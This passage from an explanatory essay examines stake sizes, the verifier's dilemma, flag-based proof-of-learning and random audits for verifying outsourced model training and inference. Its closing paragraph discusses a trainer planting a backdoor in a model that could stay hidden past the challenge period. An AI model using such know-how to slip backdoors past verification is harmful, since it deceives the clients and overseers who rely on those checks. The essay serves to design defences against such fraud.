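False rejections also limit how large the stake can be. An honest trainer with a 0.5 percent risk of losing the stake would lose money on average if it were above 3,880 dollars. So if the chance of detection is 2 percent, no stake can both deter cheats and keep honest trainers in the market unless the client pays more. Delay makes large stakes even less attractive, because keeping a stake of 1,680 dollars and the payment of 120 dollars in the contract for four weeks costs about 14 dollars in interest, which is most of the honest trainer's 20-dollar profit.

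A trainer can also weaken the deterrent by backing several jobs with one stake. A stake of 2,000 dollars is enough to deter cheating on one job at a 5 percent chance of detection. A trainer who cheats on ten jobs at once saves 900 dollars. The chance that someone detects at least one fake is about 40 percent, so the trainer loses on average about 802 dollars of stake and 60 of payments, which is less than the 900 saved. To prevent this, the network needs a separate stake for each open claim.

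The same problem arises over time when the network takes only part of the stake for each offence. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) study providers who run trained models for customers and answer thousands of queries under one stake, in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*. If each penalty takes 20 percent of the remaining stake, three penalties reduce it to 51 percent, and the next penalty is about half as large as the first. Cheating still saves the provider as much as before, so a stake that was just large enough at the start no longer deters it.

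*EigenAI* (2026) describes one such system and concludes that cheating has a negative expected payoff at any reasonable rate of challenges. But Shang and colleagues calculate that, on their assumptions about how long providers stay, a provider who always cheated in that system would earn 5.4 to 8.2 percent more than an honest one. Although taking the whole stake at the first offence would remove this advantage, it would also ruin an honest provider after one mistaken audit. Shang and colleagues propose auditing suspicious providers more often and raising the penalty for those with a bad record. In their simulations, the most profitable steady rate of cheating gained about 3 percent with the first penalty still at 20 percent, and the gain disappeared at 30 percent.

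### Why checkers stop checking

The deterrence condition assumes a fixed chance of detection, but volunteers decide for themselves whether to check. If no trainer cheats, a checker pays for the computing and finds nothing. Checkers then stop, and trainers can again cheat with little risk of being caught. Economists and blockchain researchers call this the verifier's dilemma.

Conway and colleagues model it as a game between a trainer and a checker. Neither settles on a fixed choice. The trainer cheats at random with probability

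$\frac{C}{G + L}$

where $C$ is the cost of a check, $G$ the reward for exposing a false claim, and $L$ the checker's own loss if a false claim stands. Suppose a check means repeating the 100-dollar job, the reward is half of a 1,680-dollar stake, and a false claim doesn't hurt the checker. Trainers then cheat about 12 percent of the time. If they cheated less often, checking would lose money and checkers would stop. With a sampled replay that costs 5 dollars, the cheating rate falls to 0.6 percent.

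The trainer's stake doesn't appear in this formula. In this model, a larger stake reduces cheating only if it also increases the checker's reward. Otherwise, checkers just check less often.

Shi and Joo's rule for setting the stake has the same problem. They require a stake larger than the cost of a challenge divided by the probability that the result is wrong. If a challenge costs 100 dollars, the stake must exceed 10,000 dollars when one result in a hundred is wrong and 100,000 dollars when one in a thousand is. They conclude that honesty is the only rational choice when the rule holds, but the required stake grows without limit as errors become rarer. They suggest paying some challengers to investigate even when they expect no profit from a challenge.

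Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, prove that if checkers report only "success" or "fail" and checking costs anything, no stable arrangement exists in which trainers and checkers are both always honest. When the trainer is honest, an honest check always ends in "success". A checker can report "success" without checking and avoid the cost, so honest checking is not the checker's best choice. A solution must therefore make checkers report something they can learn only by checking.

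### Paying checkers to do the work

In the attention challenge used by Conway and colleagues, the trainer first posts only a hash of the answer combined with the trainer's address. Each checker computes the answer, hashes it with their own address, and must respond publicly if the hash falls below a set threshold. A checker who hasn't computed the answer doesn't know whether to respond, and pays a penalty for a missing or wrong response. Checking is the best choice if the penalty times the chance of having to respond is greater than the cost of a check.

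In Conway and colleagues' example, the method costs 0.2 cents per query, twice the 0.1 cents of computing for the query itself, though they describe it as very cheap. If a check costs 100 dollars and one claim in ten requires a response, the penalty must exceed 1,000 dollars. The method also doesn't stop one checker from privately giving the answer to others.

Another approach is to plant errors so that checkers always have something to find. Zhao and colleagues note that earlier systems, including TrueBit, did this with deliberately false results. Planted errors work poorly for training records because a record that is false in a few places takes almost as much computation to make as a genuine one, and a checker can expose a record that is false throughout by replaying a single stretch.

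Zhao and colleagues therefore have the trainer plant harmless variations, called flags, in every genuine record. The system works as follows:

1. The protocol fixes the random seeds, and the trainer divides the run into stages and posts a hash of the weights after each one.
2. The trainer secretly chooses some stages, say 20 percent, as flags and commits to the list. In a flagged stage, the trainer uses one of two alternative seeds, which changes the order of the examples but is still honest training.
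3. The verifier picks stages at random and replays them with the normal seed. If the result doesn't match, the verifier tries one of the alternative seeds and reports which type of flag the stage seems to be.
4. The trainer reveals the list. The verifier earns a reward for each flag found, and a mismatch between the report and the list exposes a false stage.

If there were only one type of flag, a verifier could call every mismatch a flag without testing it. With two types, a trainer who disguises a false stage as a flag escapes detection only half the time, when the verifier happens to report the type the trainer declared.

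If 20 percent of stages are flags, honest checking is the verifier's best choice only when the reward per flag is at least 11 times the cost of training one stage. For a 100-dollar job with 1,000 stages, the minimum reward is 1.10 dollars per flag. A verifier who replays 50 stages then finds ten flags on average, earns 11 dollars, and spends about 6 dollars on computing. In tests on two small image tasks, verifying an honest record took 6.1 percent as long as the training. The researchers used five verifiers per job, which brought total verification time to about 30 percent of training time. At these prices, the client would pay the five verifiers at least 55 dollars.

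Trainers in these tests earned the most by training honestly, even when each verifier checked only one stage and the trainer had no stake. This makes sense because a trainer who skips more work saves more but is more likely to lose the whole payment. If one random check is certain to happen and always exposes a false stage, a trainer who skips 30 percent of the job saves 30 dollars and loses 36 on average. The researchers' proofs require more checks because they also cover races in which cheating helps a trainer finish first. For 1,000 stages, no race, and a payment of twice the training cost, their formulas require 31 checks without a stake and two with a stake equal to the payment.

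In their simulations, the flags kept verifiers checking all 50 stages as long as at least 40 percent of records were honest. Without flags, verifiers did best by accepting everything when all records were honest. The mechanism requires exact replay and assumes that trainers and verifiers don't collude. The researchers ran their tests on a single computer. *SEDULity* reuses the flags and fixes their share in advance, so a trainer who labelled every stage as a flag would look suspicious.

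### Assigning checks at random

In *Proof of Sampling* (Zhang and Wang, 2024), the network assigns checkers instead of relying on volunteers. It picks one participant at random to do a job and, with probability $p$, picks another at random to repeat it without seeing the original answer. If the two answers match, both are paid. Otherwise the network investigates and takes the stake of whoever was dishonest. The checker is paid for a correct answer even if nobody cheated, so checkers still have work when everyone is honest.

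In their design for running finished models, everyone's best choice is honesty if

$p > \frac{C}{(1-r)(R+S)}$

where $C$ is the cost of the job, $R$ the pay, $S$ the stake and $r$ the share of the network that a cheat controls. When $r$ is zero, this is the earlier deterrence condition for a cheat who spends nothing. With a cost of 100, pay of 120 and a stake of 1,000, the network must repeat at least 8.9 percent of jobs. If the cheat controls half of the network, the figure is 17.9 percent.

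Zhang and Wang argue that customers can use the answers immediately because nobody has a reason to cheat. They assume that two dishonest answers never match unless the participants collude. This is doubtful for training, because two lazy trainers could each return the starting model unchanged and so give identical answers without colluding.

Repeating whole training jobs also takes a lot of compute. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes a version in which a blockchain randomly picks one stretch between two checkpoints, and a second provider repeats only that stretch. The penalty for cheating is far larger than the payment for the job. This scheme is better at deterring skipped work than small, targeted changes.

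A network can combine random audits with open challenges. *TAO* (2025) describes a system in which users' fees pay for random audits and volunteers can challenge any other claim. If the tests rarely miss cheating, the chance of detection is about the audit rate plus the challenge rate. *EigenAI* describes a system in which small groups carry out lightweight audits that can't take anyone's stake, and a larger committee, chosen in proportion to stake, handles formal challenges. A provider loses stake only if a large majority, for example two thirds, votes against it.

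### Challenging a quality score

Checking a score usually costs much less than repeating the training, so the verifier's dilemma is less severe. If a test costs one dollar to run and one claim in a hundred is false, Shi and Joo's rule requires a stake above 100 dollars instead of 10,000. They propose that teams deposit a stake, run a set of benchmarks on a model and publish every intermediate output for challengers to inspect.

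A challenger can dispute a score only if both sides can run the same test. They need the same weights, examples, prompts, scoring code and random seed, and arithmetic that gives the same result on both machines. A slightly different score on fresh questions doesn't prove fraud, because scores vary by chance from one sample to the next.

Scoring is harder to repeat when another AI model does the grading. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* says that most such graders run on closed services, whose owners can change the model without notice. Judge, the company's alternative, runs the grading model on software that gives bit-for-bit identical results on different machines. If two providers report different grades, Verde finds the operation on which they disagree. Gensyn first used Judge to decide which answer was correct in a game where AI models bet on the answer to a reasoning problem as evidence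 gradually appeared.

Gensyn also runs Delphi, where people bet on how models will perform in live benchmarks. Gensyn's documentation says that a judge model settles the outcome. The current version also covers subjects such as sport and politics, and according to *Building Delphi*, each market's creator chooses how to settle it. Ordinary commercial models are a fast option, but outsiders can't repeat their decisions exactly. The slower option is to run open models in Gensyn's reproducible software, which produces a receipt that ties the answer to the model, prompt and settings, so that anyone can rerun the job and compare the answers.

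Ortega, Decker and Boneville say in *Introducing REE* that the receipt doesn't show whether the model was right or the benchmark was well designed. Gensyn found in its trials that the easiest way to get a wrong settlement was to write a vague prompt. A challenger who repeated the run would get the same wrong answer, so the challenge would fail. Gensyn's announcement of Judge gives no stake or challenge period, so the deterrence condition can't be applied to Judge.

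*Refereed Learning* gives a theory for cases where finding the correct answers is the expensive part. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman give the example of a researcher choosing between two models that predict how proteins interact, where checking one prediction requires a laboratory experiment. The researcher can question two competing parties, one of whom is honest.

In the simplest protocol, the researcher draws random proteins and asks both parties for each model's prediction and the correct result. If the parties disagree on any value, the researcher checks one of those values directly. Whoever was wrong is dishonest, so the researcher can trust all of the other party's values. To estimate the difference between the models to within one percentage point, a researcher working alone would need on the order of 10,000 correct answers, while a researcher using this protocol needs at most one.

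Random examples are less useful when both models are almost always right. If one is wrong on 8 inputs in a million and the other on 10, a sample of 10,000 will probably contain no errors. The parties therefore help draw examples from the inputs on which the two models disagree, using a protocol that keeps the dishonest party from biasing the selection. For simple right-or-wrong scoring, the researcher can choose a model whose error rate is at most slightly above the better one's, still with a single direct check. With only one untrusted party, the same guarantee would require checking almost every input.

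The parties do much more work and may have to evaluate the models on an exponential number of inputs. The researchers prove that no general method can avoid this. The protocol also needs questions whose answers the referee can check, so it can't settle whether one essay is better than another.

### What a stake can't cover

An anonymous participant who loses a stake can return under a new name, so deterrence depends mostly on the stake rather than on reputation. Participants can also cheat and then leave, so Shang and colleagues delay returning a departing provider's stake. A trainer can also use a second name to challenge its own false claim before anyone else does and collect the challenger's reward. If the reward is half the stake, the trainer loses only the other half, so at a 5 percent chance of detection the stake in the original example would have to rise from 1,680 to 3,360 dollars.

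Destroying the other half limits this trick but makes bribery easier. A trainer with a stake of 1,680 dollars and a payment of 120 loses 1,800 if a challenger exposes the fraud, while the challenger gains 840. Both do better if the trainer pays the challenger 1,000 to stay silent. Letting anyone check the work protects against this, because the trainer has to bribe everyone who finds the error, and three such payments would cost more than the fraud is worth. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) warns that a fixed group of appointed watchers would be vulnerable to bribes and network attacks.

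Conway and colleagues calculate that if each of ten checkers has an even chance of being malicious, there is a 99.9 percent chance that at least one is honest. This assumes that the checkers are independent and that the honest ones actually check. The estimate would not hold if one person ran several of the checkers, or if the model were so confidential that only two or three firms could see it.

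Challengers also need the evidence. A trainer who withholds the data or checkpoints could let the period run out before anyone can repeat the work. Conway and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen, and Su and colleagues require the trainer to keep the evidence available. A safer rule would start the period only when the files are public, and the trainer would lose the dispute if any were missing. Shi and Joo suggest permanent public storage. None of these arrangements suits a client with private data, and Su and colleagues offer no privacy during disputes.

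The largest gap in deterrence arises when causing harm is worth more to the cheat than the stake. If the savings on computing are negligible, the payment and stake together must exceed the outside gain multiplied by $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the chance of detection. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a verifier who checks 50 of 1,000 stages has a one in 40 chance of catching a single false stage disguised as a flag. To deter a trainer who would gain a million dollars from one such stage, the client would need to require a stake of about 39 million dollars. A backdoor may also stay hidden until after the challenge period, when the trainer has already recovered the stake. If a model could do this much damage, the client would need to have the whole training run repeated before using it.
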